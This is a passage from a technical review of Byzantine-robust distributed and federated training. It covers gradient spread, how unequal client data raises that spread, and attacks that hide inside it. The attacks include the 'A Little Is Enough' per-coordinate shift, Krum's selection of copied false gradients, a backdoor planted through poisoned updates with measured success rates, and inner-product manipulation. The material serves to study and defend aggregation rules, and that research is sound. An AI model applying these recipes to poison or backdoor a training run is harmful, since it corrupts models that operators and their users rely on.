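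The other rule, Minimum-Diameter Averaging (MDA), averages the group of n − f gradients whose two most distant members are closest together. A batch size of 32 was enough to meet MDA's limit when one worker was Byzantine, but with five Byzantine workers even 256 was too small. The first 100 steps are also a favourable time to measure, since the true gradient is usually large at the start of training.

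In a separate test with 20 workers, eight of them Byzantine, an attack that stayed within the spread of the honest gradients cut the accuracy of a model trained with MDA from 67% to about 40%. El Mhamdi and colleagues attribute the loss to the broken variance condition, and the finding that larger batches made training more robust supports this explanation. But a 40% share of attackers is a serious problem for almost any rule, and the test does not show how much of the damage a smaller spread would have prevented.

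That attack comes from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019), which drew attention to the spread as a weakness. Its conference abstract states that the variance between workers is "indeed high enough even for simple datasets such as MNIST". One of the paper's NeurIPS reviewers was surprised that the main text elaborated little on this point. The reviewer wanted a thorough analysis of what was wrong with the assumptions behind existing defences, and thought it would make the paper more significant.

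The criticism matters because the abstract of *A Little Is Enough* offers only indirect evidence of the spread's size. It reports that fewer than 25% of the workers could degrade accuracy by 50% on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. An attack that works inside the spread shows that the spread was large enough for that attack in that system, but not how large it was or how small it would have to be for the defence to hold. The meta-review that NeurIPS published adds that some of the defences may still be robust in the setting their designers intended. Another reviewer objected that three models on small datasets, with one fixed arrangement of workers, were not enough to validate an attack.

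The two groups compared the ratio with each rule's limit, which comes closer to what the first reviewer wanted. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) adds some support, since it also reports large gradient variance on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. However, all these experiments used small image classifiers, and the measured gap depends on the batch size the researchers chose.

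### Changes during training and differences between layers

No fixed batch size is safe for a whole training run. *Fall of Empires* (2019) points out that the ratio rises as the true gradient shrinks, so Krum's condition must eventually fail if any noise remains. This happens sooner when training goes well. If the gradient becomes ten times shorter while the noise stays the same, the ratio rises a hundredfold, and batches would have to be a hundred times as large to bring it back down.

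A model that can fit every training example perfectly is a partial exception. Each example's gradient shrinks to zero at the minimum, so the noise disappears along with the signal, and their ratio depends on which shrinks faster. The gradient noise scale usually rises during training, which suggests that the signal shrinks faster for most of a run.

In differentially private training, workers deliberately add random noise to their gradients so that the server learns little about any single example. With a billion parameters and a standard deviation of only 0.001 per coordinate, this noise adds 1,000 to the spread without making the true gradient any longer. Operators who want both privacy and protection against Byzantine workers therefore start with a worse ratio of spread to gradient length than those who want only the protection.

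The total spread also hides differences between layers. *LEGATO* (Varma, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studied a small network with two convolutional and two dense layers. Each of ten workers held 1,000 randomly drawn MNIST images, so the data was i.i.d. In every round, the study stacked the ten gradients for one layer into a matrix and divided the matrix's norm by the sum of the lengths of the workers' gradients.

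For about 150 rounds, this figure was similar for the biases of the first convolutional layer and the weights of the first dense layer. After that, the figure for the biases became clearly larger and fluctuated more. When two of the ten workers sent random vectors with a standard deviation of 200 per coordinate, the gap opened earlier and the figure for the biases fluctuated even more. Varma and colleagues conclude that layers whose norms vary more across rounds are more vulnerable to attack, and designed an aggregation rule that relies more on past gradients for those layers.

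Their figure does not measure the spread. If all ten workers sent identical gradients, the spread would be zero but the matrix would still have a positive norm. A rising figure can mean that honest workers' gradients differ more on a layer, or that the layer accounts for more of the gradient. The results are good evidence that layers behave differently over time, but only weak evidence of how much the workers' gradients differ on each one.

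Differences between layers matter to a defence because layers vary so much in size. The first convolutional layer in this network has 32 biases, while the first dense layer has 1,179,648 weights, or 98% of all the parameters. Krum adds up squared differences over the whole gradient, so the dense layer will usually dominate its scores. If every coordinate had the same variance, the 32 biases would contribute less than 0.003% of the total spread, and even with a thousand times the variance they would contribute under 3%. Krum can therefore miss an unusual value in a small layer, whereas the median compares that value only with other workers' values for the same parameter.

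### What to expect in large models

The networks in the 400-run measurement are tiny compared with current language models. For a larger model, the gradient noise scale gives an estimate of the ratio without any new experiment. Since the ratio for i.i.d. workers is about the noise scale divided by each worker's batch size b, the limits for Krum and the median become minimum batch sizes:

- Krum: b > η(n,f)² × noise scale
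- Median: b > (n − f) × noise scale.

With 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, each worker would need a batch 551 times the noise scale to satisfy Krum's condition, or 39 times to satisfy the median's. If the noise scale were 2,000 examples, each worker would need about 1.1 million examples for Krum and 78,000 for the median.

Operators have little other reason to use such batches. The noise scale roughly indicates the largest useful total batch across all workers. If an operator sets the total batch equal to the noise scale and divides it equally among n workers, each worker's batch is the noise scale divided by n. The variance-norm ratio is then about n, regardless of the model's size. Larger total batches lower the ratio in proportion, but even a total batch ten times the noise scale leaves it at about n/10.

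Suppose 20 equal participants, about as many as Covenant-72B had, each send a gradient at every step. When the total batch equals the noise scale, the ratio is about 20, so two honest gradients are nearly perpendicular. With one Byzantine participant, the limit on the ratio is 1/42 for Krum and 1/19 for the median, so the ratio is about 850 times too high for Krum and 380 times too high for the median.

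A large training run with this batch size almost certainly does not meet the proven condition, but the median need not fail. With normally distributed noise, one attacker among 20 workers can shift the median by only about 0.07 standard deviations. At a ratio of 20, one standard deviation is about 4.5 times the length of the true gradient, so the shift is less than a third of that length, too small to reverse the expected update. Five attackers can shift the median by about 0.42 standard deviations, or 1.9 times the gradient's length, which is enough to reverse the update. The number of attackers may therefore matter more than whether the run meets the proven condition.

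Model size alone does not seem to make the ratio worse, since the models that Aach and colleagues compared had similar noise scales at the same loss. But larger models usually reach a lower loss, and the noise scale rises as the loss falls. With a fixed batch size, the ratio should be highest late in training. Systems whose participants take many local steps before reporting need a separate measurement, because noise and signal build up differently over those steps.

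### When the variance may be infinite

All these calculations assume that the noise has a finite variance, and some also assume that it is normally distributed. Baruch and colleagues also rely on a normal distribution, which they justify by the i.i.d. assumption, but i.i.d. values can come from any distribution. Averaging many examples usually brings a worker's gradient closer to a normal distribution, but the usual argument for this requires a finite variance.

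Noise has heavy tails when extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. In *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Learning under Heterogeneity and Heavy Tails*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues assume that the expected value of ‖e‖ʰ is finite for such noise, where e is the noise in the gradient of a single example and the tail index h is between 1 and 2. When h = 2, this is the ordinary assumption of finite variance. When h is smaller, the variance may be infinite. In that case, any particular set of gradients still has a finite spread, but the average spread over more and more steps does not approach a stable value, because eventually a single enormous gradient outweighs everything before it.

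Larger batches also help less. For a distribution with tail index h, the typical error of an average over b samples shrinks in proportion to b^(1/h − 1). The table shows how much larger a batch must be to make the typical error ten times smaller.

| Tail index h | Typical error shrinks as | Batch must grow by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | b^(−1/2) | 100 |
| 1.5 | b^(−1/3) | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | b^(−1/6) | 1,000,000 |

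When workers sample from a fixed dataset, the variance of their gradients is finite, because a finite set of examples has a largest gradient at any given setting of the parameters. Infinite variance is still a useful idealisation when a few examples have gradients so large that a batch of realistic size seldom includes them. Researchers who measure the variance over a short stretch of training may then miss these examples and underestimate the spread.

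Tao and colleagues tested three robust rules on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of noise, combining each with nearest neighbour mixing, which replaces every gradient with the average of its closest neighbours. Heavy-tailed noise reduced accuracy from 56.5% to 46.9% with Krum, from 48.2% to 40.3% with the trimmed mean and from 46.4% to 39.1% with the geometric median. In a separate experiment without Byzantine workers, ordinary training with momentum showed sudden collapses in accuracy, and robust aggregation greatly reduced them. Discarding extreme gradients can thus help even when all workers are honest, although it is not enough to restore the accuracy lost to heavy-tailed noise.

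Theorists have begun to drop the assumption of finite variance. Tao and colleagues prove convergence with high probability for any h above 1, using clipping and fixed-length updates. Bolatov, Horváth and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness*, assume a finite variance in their main theorem but explain how to extend the proof to heavier tails. They also measure an aggregation rule's error against the mean distance of honest gradients from their average, whereas most papers use the mean squared distance. The mean distance suits heavy tails because its expected value is finite for any h above 1, even when the expected spread is infinite.

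It is less clear how often i.i.d. workers face such noise. Tao and colleagues cite studies that found heavy tails in deep learning generally, but the federated learning studies they rely on attribute much of the problem to differences between the clients' data.

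## How unequal data between workers raises the spread

Larger batches reduce sampling noise but not the offsets between workers' full gradients. The size of these offsets depends on how the workers' data differs.

### Four kinds of inequality

**Label proportions.** Suppose one worker's photographs are 80% cats and 20% dogs, and another's are 20% cats and 80% dogs. If cats and dogs look the same in both collections, the workers share an average gradient for cats, γ_cat, and one for dogs, γ_dog. Their expected gradients are 0.8γ_cat + 0.2γ_dog and 0.2γ_cat + 0.8γ_dog, which differ by 0.6(γ_cat − γ_dog). For any number of classes, Bao and He (2022), in *BOBA*, write worker i's expected gradient as

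Σ pᵢ_z γ_z, summed over the classes z,

where pᵢ_z is the share of class z in the worker's data. With ten classes, the offsets therefore lie in at most nine dimensions, even if the model has a billion parameters. Bao and He found this pattern in honest gradients on MNIST, where most of the variance lay in nine directions.

**Inputs.** Two hospitals may diagnose the same diseases with different scanners, so the gradient for each class depends on the hospital. In linear regression, doubling a worker's inputs without changing its best parameter makes its gradient four times as long. As in the earlier two-worker example, the workers' gradients then differ more the further the model is from their shared best parameter.

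Some differences in inputs reduce accuracy much more than others. Siomos, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Dataset Simulation*, grouped the photographs in Tiny ImageNet by main object and gave each group to one client. Accuracy was 6.95 percentage points lower than with a random split. Grouping by a criterion called "time" lowered it by only 2.47 points. Grouping by main object also separates the classes, so differences in label proportions between clients probably explain part of the larger drop.

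The relation between input and label can differ between workers, so that the same input has different correct answers. For example, one person finishes "see you at" with "work" and another with "school". In linear regression, the workers then have different best parameters, so their gradients differ even where the average gradient is zero.

When all data comes from one distribution and each worker sends one gradient from an equal-sized batch of fresh examples, the amount of data a worker holds does not change its expected gradient. If each worker instead samples from a fixed dataset, its expected gradient is offset from the distribution's, typically by more when the dataset is small. The full gradient over D random examples has variance s/D, where s is the per-example variance, so the offset for a worker with 100 examples is typically ten times as long as for one with 10,000. The amount of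 data matters more when workers go through all their data before reporting, because those with more data take more steps.

### Splitting one dataset among simulated workers

Few real federated datasets are public, so most researchers divide an ordinary dataset among simulated workers. The most extreme common split gives each worker a single class, as Allouah and colleagues did with MNIST. Each worker's full gradient is then the gradient for its class.

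A Dirichlet split draws random lists of shares that add up to 1 from a Dirichlet distribution, whose concentration parameter α controls how even the shares are. Researchers use these lists in two main ways. In *Adaptive Federated Learning with Auto-Tuned Clients* (2023), each client gets its own list of label proportions. In *Recovering Labels from Local Updates in Federated Learning* (2024), each class gets a list that divides its examples among the clients, so clients also end up with different amounts of data. *Local Performance vs. Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) tests unequal label proportions and unequal amounts of data separately and together.

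The table shows what to expect for one worker when there are ten equally common classes and the Dirichlet distribution has parameter α for each class.

| α | Typical deviation of a class from 10% | Expected share of the largest class | Expected number of classes below 1% | Heterogeneity, relative to one class per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 points | 15% | almost 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 9 points | 29% | 0.9 | 9% |
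| 0.1 | 21 points | 66% | 6.2 | 50% |

At α = 10, a worker with 1,000 images thus has roughly 70 to 130 images of most classes. At α = 0.1, it has about 660 images of one class and fewer than ten of each of about six others. *Q-LocalAdam* (2026) reports almost the same concentration in an actual split of CIFAR-10, where a worker's largest class made up 65.7% of its data on average at α = 0.1 and 10.6% with i.i.d. data.

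The last column assumes that workers differ only in their label proportions. For c equally common classes, Dirichlet shares have 1/(cα + 1) times the variances and covariances they would have if each worker held one randomly chosen class. Heterogeneity scales by the same factor, which is 1/(10α + 1) for ten classes. Lowering α from 10 to 1 multiplies heterogeneity by about nine, but going from 0.1 to one class per worker only doubles it.

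The definition of α varies between papers. Siomos and colleagues define the split by multiplying α by each class's share of the whole dataset, so with ten equal classes, their α = 10 corresponds to α = 1 in the table.

### Measured similarity at different values of α

Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, measured the similarity between clients' updates at four values of α. They divided CIFAR-10 among 20 clients and trained a network with 62,000 parameters for 60 rounds, using ten random seeds per setting. Each client went through its data once per round, which took 62 steps on average. The server combined the updates with UPGrad, a rule designed to avoid raising any client's loss.

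| α | Mean cosine similarity | Pairs with negative similarity | Spread / squared length of average update | Largest client / smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.081 | 50% | 7 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0.029 | 55% | 12 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.005 | 57% | 17 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | −0.014 | 60% | 26 | 39.6 |

The cosines look almost the same, but small changes matter when there are many clients. If K updates have equal length and a mean pairwise cosine of c, the spread divided by the squared length of their average is

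(K − 1)(1 − c) / (1 + (K − 1)c).

The fourth column applies this formula to the measured cosines. Twenty perpendicular updates would give 19. The formula also explains why, as Gwardys and colleagues point out, the mean cosine of K updates cannot fall below −1/(K − 1), which is −0.053 for 20 clients.

The ratio is a rough estimate, because the updates differed in length and the cosines are averages over many rounds, but it suggests that much of the spread does not come from differences in label proportions. At α = 10, those differences produce only about 1% of the heterogeneity of a one-class split, yet the ratio is already 7. Most of that probably comes from sampling noise, chance differences between small local datasets and the many local steps. From α = 10 to α = 0.1, the Dirichlet formula predicts a fifty-fold rise in heterogeneity at fixed model parameters, but the estimated ratio rises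 less than fourfold.

Gwardys and colleagues also gave five clients two classes each, with no class in common. The mean cosine between their updates was −0.151, and in an average round 99% of pairs had a negative cosine. The formula gives a ratio of about 12 for this split, compared with 4 for five perpendicular updates.

An average can hide clients whose gradients disagree sharply. In a larger set of runs at α = 0.5, the mean cosine was close to zero, but the most opposed pair reached −0.65. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) measures heterogeneity by the largest distance between any honest worker's full gradient and the average. If nine workers have an offset of −1 and one has an offset of 9, the mean squared offset is 9, but the largest squared offset is 81.

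### How closely the splits resemble real data

Dirichlet splits mainly change label proportions. On Tiny ImageNet with ten clients, Siomos and colleagues compared a label split at α = 0.1 with a split that grouped visually similar images. Labels differed between clients by similar amounts in the two splits, with average divergences of 0.57 and 0.66, but image features differed about 18 times as much in the visual split. Compared with a random split, accuracy fell by 3.1 points with the label split and 9.8 points with the visual split.

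Siomos and colleagues also measured three datasets with natural divisions. FEMNIST divides handwriting by writer, Fed-ISIC2019 divides photographs of skin lesions among six clients, and Office-Caltech10 has images from four sources.

| Split | Difference in labels | Difference in image features |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, Dirichlet α = 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.006 |
| FEMNIST, by writer | 0.13 | 0.043 |
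| Fed-ISIC2019, original clients | 0.12 | 0.027 |
| Office-Caltech10, by source | 0.01 | 0.016 |

These figures come from different datasets with different numbers of clients, so only large gaps between them are meaningful. They suggest that a split at α = 0.1 exaggerates differences in labels and understates differences in inputs. *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?* (2021) found the same contrast within one handwriting dataset. Each real client's data formed a tight cluster, whereas a client's data in a label-based split looked much like the whole dataset, even though its labels were more uneven. The likely reason, given in *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021), is that such splits assume all clients' data comes from the same random process.

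According to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (2026), training with a fixed α often converges faster and more smoothly than real deployments do, partly because the splits do not reproduce the long tail of client sizes or the way clients join and leave. The paper recommends reporting α along with the random seeds, the classes each client holds and the distribution of client sizes.

The choice of split can change which method looks best. Siomos and colleagues compared seven federated training methods, and FedSAM came last under label skew and first under the visual split when training started from random parameters. Researchers should not treat a test of a Byzantine defence at a single α as evidence about hospitals or phones in general. They can at least vary the inputs too. *Federated Learning With L0 Constraint Via Probabilistic Gates For Sparsity* (2025), for example, describes shifting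 each client's input features by a different random amount.

### Three sources of spread in linear regression

Toso and colleagues derived the spread from a model of the data in September 2026. Each honest worker i has its own true parameter θᵢ*, and its targets follow

y = θᵢ*x + label noise.

Each round, every worker draws τ fresh examples and computes the gradient of the mean squared error over them. All workers' inputs have the same covariance, scaled so that the average squared input is 1 when there is one input.

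With one parameter, worker i's gradient is

gᵢ = 2qᵢ(θ − θᵢ*) − 2uᵢ,

where qᵢ is the batch average of x² and uᵢ is the batch average of the label noise times x. Their expected values are 1 and 0. Writing qᵢ as 1 + (qᵢ − 1) separates the gradient into the average m, the offset aᵢ and the noise eᵢ:

- m = 2(θ − θ̄*), where θ̄* is the average of the workers' true parameters
- aᵢ = 2(θ̄* − θᵢ*)
- eᵢ = 2(qᵢ − 1)(θ − θᵢ*) − 2uᵢ.

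The offset depends only on how far the worker's true parameter is from the average, so it does not change with the model's parameter θ or the batch size τ. The noise has two sources. Label noise with variance σ² enters through uᵢ and contributes variance 4σ²/τ. The other source is the batch's inputs, whose average square is seldom exactly 1. The deviation from 1 multiplies θ − θᵢ*, so it produces more noise when the model is far from the worker's true parameter.

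Let V be the mean squared distance of the true parameters from θ̄*, and k the variance of x². For H honest workers,

expected spread = 4V + (1 − 1/H) · (4/τ) · [σ² + k(V + (θ − θ̄*)²)].

Suppose four workers have true parameters 1, 1, 3 and 3, so θ̄* = 2 and V = 1. Let σ² and k also be 1. The table compares a model far from the optimum, at θ = 12, with one at the optimum.

| Examples per round τ | True parameters | Label noise | Input term at θ = 12 | Input term at θ = 2 | Spread at θ = 12 | Spread at θ = 2 |
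|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.3 | 30.3 | 0.3 | 34.6 | 4.6 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.03 | 3.03 | 0.03 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.003 | 0.303 | 0.003 | 4.3 | 4.0 |

Raising the batch size τ from 10 to 1,000 removes 88% of the spread far from the optimum, but only 13% at the optimum. Someone who tests this only early in training could therefore conclude that large batches solve the problem, although they would help little later on.

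For models with many parameters, Toso and colleagues prove an upper bound with the same three parts. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it holds with high probability for the average spread over a training run, once τ is large enough. They also assume bounded inputs and label noise without heavy tails. A similar bound covers some nonlinear models, but it uses differences between the workers' true functions instead of their true parameters, and it requires all honest workers to draw inputs from the same distribution.

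The assumption of equal covariance excludes many of the input differences found in real data. Toso and colleagues mention that an operator can rescale inputs to meet it. But if each worker rescales by its own covariance, the workers' true parameters will differ instead. For example, a worker that halves its inputs needs a parameter twice as large to make the same predictions.

The assumption of fresh samples is reasonable for a phone that keeps receiving new text, but less so for a hospital with a fixed archive, where part of the label noise becomes a permanent offset. Toso and colleagues leave fixed datasets and local steps to future work.

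### What remains at the optimum

In the four-worker example, the full gradients at θ = 2 are 2, 2, −2 and −2. Their average is zero, but each worker training alone would still move the model. *Minibatch vs Local SGD for Heterogeneous Distributed Learning* (2020) measures disagreement at such a point by the average squared length of the workers' full gradients. Here this heterogeneity is 4, and the variance-norm ratio is infinite because the average gradient is zero.

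Dezhboro, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout*, state that disagreement at the optimum is zero if and only if all honest workers' losses have the same minimiser. This is true for convex losses. For non-convex losses, a worker's gradient can also be zero at a maximum or a saddle point, so zero disagreement does not prove that the workers share a minimiser.

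An overparameterised model has enough parameters to fit its whole training set. If it fits every honest worker's examples perfectly, the gradient differences caused by unequal data vanish at the minimum, as does the sampling noise, even if each worker holds examples of a different class.

This has limits. If two workers have the same input with different labels, no model can fit both unless it also receives information about which worker it is serving. With the usual classification loss, a model can approach zero loss but cannot reach it with finite parameters, so a little spread remains. An operator may also stop training long before the model fits everything, and the spread can be large during the run even when it would eventually disappear.

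### Several local steps between messages

Each local step that a federated client takes before reporting moves its model closer to the optimum for its own data. *SCAFFOLD* (2019) calls the resulting error client drift.

In the four-worker example, suppose each client uses its full gradient and a learning rate of 0.01. Each step then reduces its distance from its own true parameter by 2%. After K steps, the client's total change is

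(θ − θᵢ*)(1 − 0.98ᴷ).

The spread of these changes is 0.0004 after one step, 0.033 after ten and 0.75 after 100. It approaches 1, the variance of the true parameters, as clients reach their own optima. The squared length of the average change grows by the same factor, so the ratio of the spread to that squared length stays constant. However, more local steps increase the share of the spread that comes from heterogeneity. Over a modest number of steps K, each client's offsets add up in the same direction, so their squared length grows roughly with K², while independent sampling noise partly cancels, so its variance grows roughly with K.

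When the clients' losses have different curvatures, local steps also bias the average. Suppose client A has the loss θ²/2 and client B has 3(θ − 4)²/2. Their gradients at θ = 3 are 3 and −3, which cancel, so θ = 3 is the joint optimum and averaging after a single step leaves the model there. If each client instead trains to its own optimum, they end at 0 and 4. The server averages these to 2, which moves the model away from the joint optimum.

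Unequal amounts of data also make the updates differ in length. In Gwardys and colleagues' runs at α = 0.1, clients took between 1 and 240 local steps per round, with a momentum factor of 0.9. If the gradient stayed constant, 240 such steps would produce an update about 2,300 times as long as a single step would. Real gradients change between steps, so the actual gap was probably smaller. Dividing each update by its number of steps would remove part of the gap.

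Client updates also become less aligned with their starting gradients as training progresses. Gwardys and colleagues compared each client's update with its full gradient at the start of the same round. The median cosine similarity was between 0.85 and 0.95 in the first round at every α. By round 60 it had fallen to between 0.24 and 0.29 for α of 0.5 or more, and to 0.53 for α = 0.1. Gradient measurements are therefore a poor substitute for update measurements late in training, and the cosines at different α describe only the spread of updates.

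*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Federated Averaging with Heterogeneous Data* (2022) measures how far the average of the clients' models moves when they all start at the joint optimum and take several local steps. On many realistic federated datasets this movement was close to zero, far below what bounds based on gradient dissimilarity suggest. The clients' updates can still differ when their average barely moves. For example, the four regression workers have an average movement of exactly zero at θ = 2, but their updates after 100 steps have a spread of 0.75. Plain averaging works well in that case if every worker is honest, but a server looking for outliers still has to allow for the full distance between the updates.

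## How an attacker hides inside the spread

A robust aggregation rule has to tolerate the distances between honest gradients, and an attacker can exploit that tolerance. If false gradients lie no farther out than honest ones, the server has no obvious reason to discard them. Two attacks from 2019 work this way, and researchers were still testing defences against both in 2026.

### A shift measured in standard deviations

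The attack by Baruch and colleagues treats every coordinate separately:

1. The f Byzantine workers compute ordinary gradients on their own data and pool them.
2. For each coordinate, they calculate the mean and the standard deviation σ of the pooled values.
3. They all send the same vector, whose value in each coordinate is the mean shifted by zσ.

The attacker uses the same number z in every coordinate and wants it as large as the defence allows. In the original experiments, the workers sent updated parameters instead of gradients. After a single SGD step, the two differ only by a known offset and a constant factor, so the analysis is the same.

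The attacker doesn't need to see honest workers' gradients. If the data is i.i.d., the Byzantine workers' own gradients come from the same distribution as everyone else's, and averaging 12 of them estimates each coordinate's mean to within about 0.29σ. A NeurIPS reviewer of Baruch and colleagues' paper noted that the evaluation did not state whether the 12 malicious workers had access only to their own data. If they also had access to other workers' data, the experiments would not support the claim that the attack works without it.

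### The largest shift that captures the median

Suppose 24 of 50 workers are Byzantine and all report the same high value. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values happen to be higher still. The false value then sits in the middle of the sorted list and becomes the median. In general the attacker needs

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

honest values beyond the false one, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. The largest suitable z is the one at which about s honest values can be expected to lie farther out.

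The preprint finds z from the condition Φ(z) < (n − s)/n, where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. If the attacker controls 24 of 50 workers, the bound is 48/50, or 0.96, which gives z = 1.75. The NeurIPS review uses (n − f − s)/(n − f) as the bound instead, which is 24/26 and gives z = 1.43.

The reviewer's version is right for this purpose, because only the n − f honest workers can supply the values beyond the false one. At 1.75σ, only about one of the 26 honest values lies farther out on average, and the attacker needs two. If the noise is normal, the attacker captures the median in about 28% of coordinates with a shift of 1.75σ and in about 60% with 1.43σ. The attacker loses little when an attempt fails, since the median then lies at or near the highest honest values.

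The limit falls quickly when there are fewer attackers:

| Values being aggregated | False values | Honest values needed beyond them | z, preprint | z, review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24 | 2 of 26 | 1.75 | 1.43 |
| 51 | 12 | 14 of 39 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 25 | 12 | 1 of 13 | 1.75 | 1.43 |

The main MNIST experiment (the second row) had 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine. Both formulas give a limit well under 1, yet Baruch and colleagues used a shift of 1.5σ. They started from the 1.75 in the 50-worker example and subtracted a margin for errors in the estimated means and standard deviations.

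The attack still did damage, because an attacker can move the median without making it one of the false values. As calculated earlier, 12 false values on the high side move the median of 51 by about 0.39σ. Raising z beyond the limit doesn't change this shift, so z is a poor measure of harm for a defender.

Bulyan is a better explanation for the choice of 1.5. Its first stage keeps 25 of the 51 gradients. If those include all 12 false ones, 48% of the gradients reaching the second stage are false, so the first stage, meant as an extra filter, can double the attacker's share. The third row of the table shows this case, with a limit of 1.43 by the reviewer's formula and 1.75 by the preprint's. With normal noise, the median of those 25 values would move by about 1.4σ, more than three times as far as the median of all 51.

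### Why Krum picks the false gradient

Krum looks for the gradient with the closest neighbours, on the assumption that honest gradients resemble each other more than they resemble false ones. In a space with many dimensions, honest gradients are not close to each other. If each differs from the true gradient m by independent noise with total variance v, then:

- An honest gradient lies at a squared distance of about v from m.
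- Two honest gradients lie about 2v apart, because their noise adds up.
- A false gradient shifted by z standard deviations in every coordinate lies about z²v from m and (1 + z²)v from each honest gradient.
- Copies of the false gradient lie at distance zero from each other.

The honest gradients form a shell around m, with none near the centre. When z is below 1, the false gradient is closer to the honest gradients than they are to one another, so even one copy can have the best score.

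Byzantine workers gain a larger advantage when several of them send the same false gradient. With 51 workers, 10 of them Byzantine, and z = 1, Krum scores each gradient by adding up the squared distances to its 39 nearest neighbours. A false gradient has nine copies at distance zero and 30 honest neighbours at a squared distance of 2v each, so it scores 60v. An honest gradient has 39 neighbours at 2v each, so it scores 78v. Krum picks the gradient with the lowest score, so the server updates the model with a false one.

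In this example, the false gradient wins when z is below about 1.26. If the attackers estimate m from their own ten gradients, the error adds v/10 to each squared distance. This raises the false score at z = 1 to 63v, still far below 78v.

This idealised calculation assumes that every worker has the same variance and that the noise is spread over so many independent coordinates that all distances are close to their expected values. Its prediction is wrong for the MNIST experiment with 12 Byzantine workers and z = 1.5. It gives the false gradient a score of 84.5v and the honest one 74v, so Krum should have rejected the false gradient, but Baruch and colleagues report that Krum selected it. Real distances vary between workers and steps, and the attackers' estimate of σ varies too, but the preprint does not contain the measurements needed to tell which of these mattered.

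Copies also help an attacker in cruder attacks. According to *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025), Krum's assumption fails when malicious updates are more similar to each other than honest ones are. In many of the paper's tests, Krum's accuracy under attack stayed close to its accuracy without one, but its accuracy on MNIST fluctuated sharply when the attackers trained on wrong labels.

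### What the attack did to accuracy

To find out how large a shift does harm, Baruch and colleagues first shifted every worker's parameters, with no defence at the server:

| Shift applied to all workers | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of half a standard deviation lowered accuracy by 7 percentage points on MNIST and 31 on CIFAR-10. The paper's explanation is that CIFAR-10 is a harder task, so gradients vary more between workers and one standard deviation is a larger shift.

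They then tested a 1σ shift on CIFAR-10, with the attacker controlling 20% of the workers. The reported drops are relative to the accuracy without an attack, since a model with 59.6% accuracy cannot lose 66 percentage points. The second column below is a rough calculation for 10 attackers among 51 workers with normally distributed noise, assuming that Krum always picks a false gradient.

| Aggregation rule | Estimated shift of the output | Reported drop in accuracy | Accuracy left |
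|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2σ | 28% | 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.5σ | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 0.7σ | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 1σ | 66% | 20% |

The model loses more accuracy under rules whose output the attacker can move further. Krum's 20% is almost the same as the 20.9% from shifting all workers by 1σ, which suggests that Krum picked a false gradient at nearly every step.

The plain average does best because it uses all 51 values. Ten false values shifted by 1σ move it by only 10/51 of a standard deviation. The trimmed mean in these tests kept the 31 values nearest the median, and a shift of 1σ usually leaves all ten false values among them. The rule instead discards honest values on the opposite side of the median, so the attackers' share rises from 20% to about 32%. Krum keeps only one gradient, so if that gradient is false, no honest values are averaged with it.

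Averaging is still unsafe, because one enormous vector can wreck the model. Baruch and colleagues point out that an attacker who doesn't know whether the server uses averaging or a robust rule can prepare for both by having one Byzantine worker send an enormous vector while the others send the small shift. The enormous vector ruins an average, and a robust rule discards it but lets the small shifts through.

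Very few attackers are enough to harm training with Krum. With only 5% of the workers Byzantine and a shift of 1σ, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 33%. The distance calculation plausibly explains this. At z = 1, two copies of the false gradient are enough to give it a lower expected score than the honest ones, but the margin is so small that ordinary variation in the distances should often reverse the order.

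El-Mhamdi and colleagues repeated the attack and measured very similar accuracies for Krum, about 80% on MNIST and 20% on CIFAR-10. They used a different CIFAR-10 network and the version of Krum that averages several gradients, so the result does not depend on one implementation.

The attacker can also use the permitted range to plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a chosen answer when a certain pattern appears. Baruch and colleagues had the attackers train a model to label any image with a bright 5 × 5 square in one corner as a zero, then cut each parameter back to within 0.2σ of the mean. With 12 of 51 workers Byzantine, the results were:

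| Aggregation rule | Backdoor works, MNIST | Backdoor works, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on normal images, MNIST | Accuracy on normal images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 36.9% | 7.3% | 96.0% | 59.1% |
| Trimmed mean | 100% | 80.7% | 95.3% | 55.6% |
| Bulyan | 99.9% | 84.3% | 95.3% | 51.9% |
| Krum | 100% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 52.5% |

A backdoor is arguably worse for the operator than a failed training run. On MNIST, accuracy on normal images fell by less than one percentage point, so an operator who checked only that figure would have no reason to investigate. Averaging resisted the backdoor with a limit of 0.2σ, but in another MNIST experiment, with a limit of 1σ and more weight on the backdoor, it worked every time under averaging too.

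### Inner-product manipulation

The shift of zσ takes no account of which way the true gradient points. Inner-product manipulation, the attack in *Fall of Empires*, does. All Byzantine workers send

−ε · ḡ,

where ḡ is the average of the honest gradients and ε is a positive number. The aim is to make the inner product, or dot product, of the server's output and the true gradient negative. The update then raises the loss on average, even if the output is close to the honest gradients.

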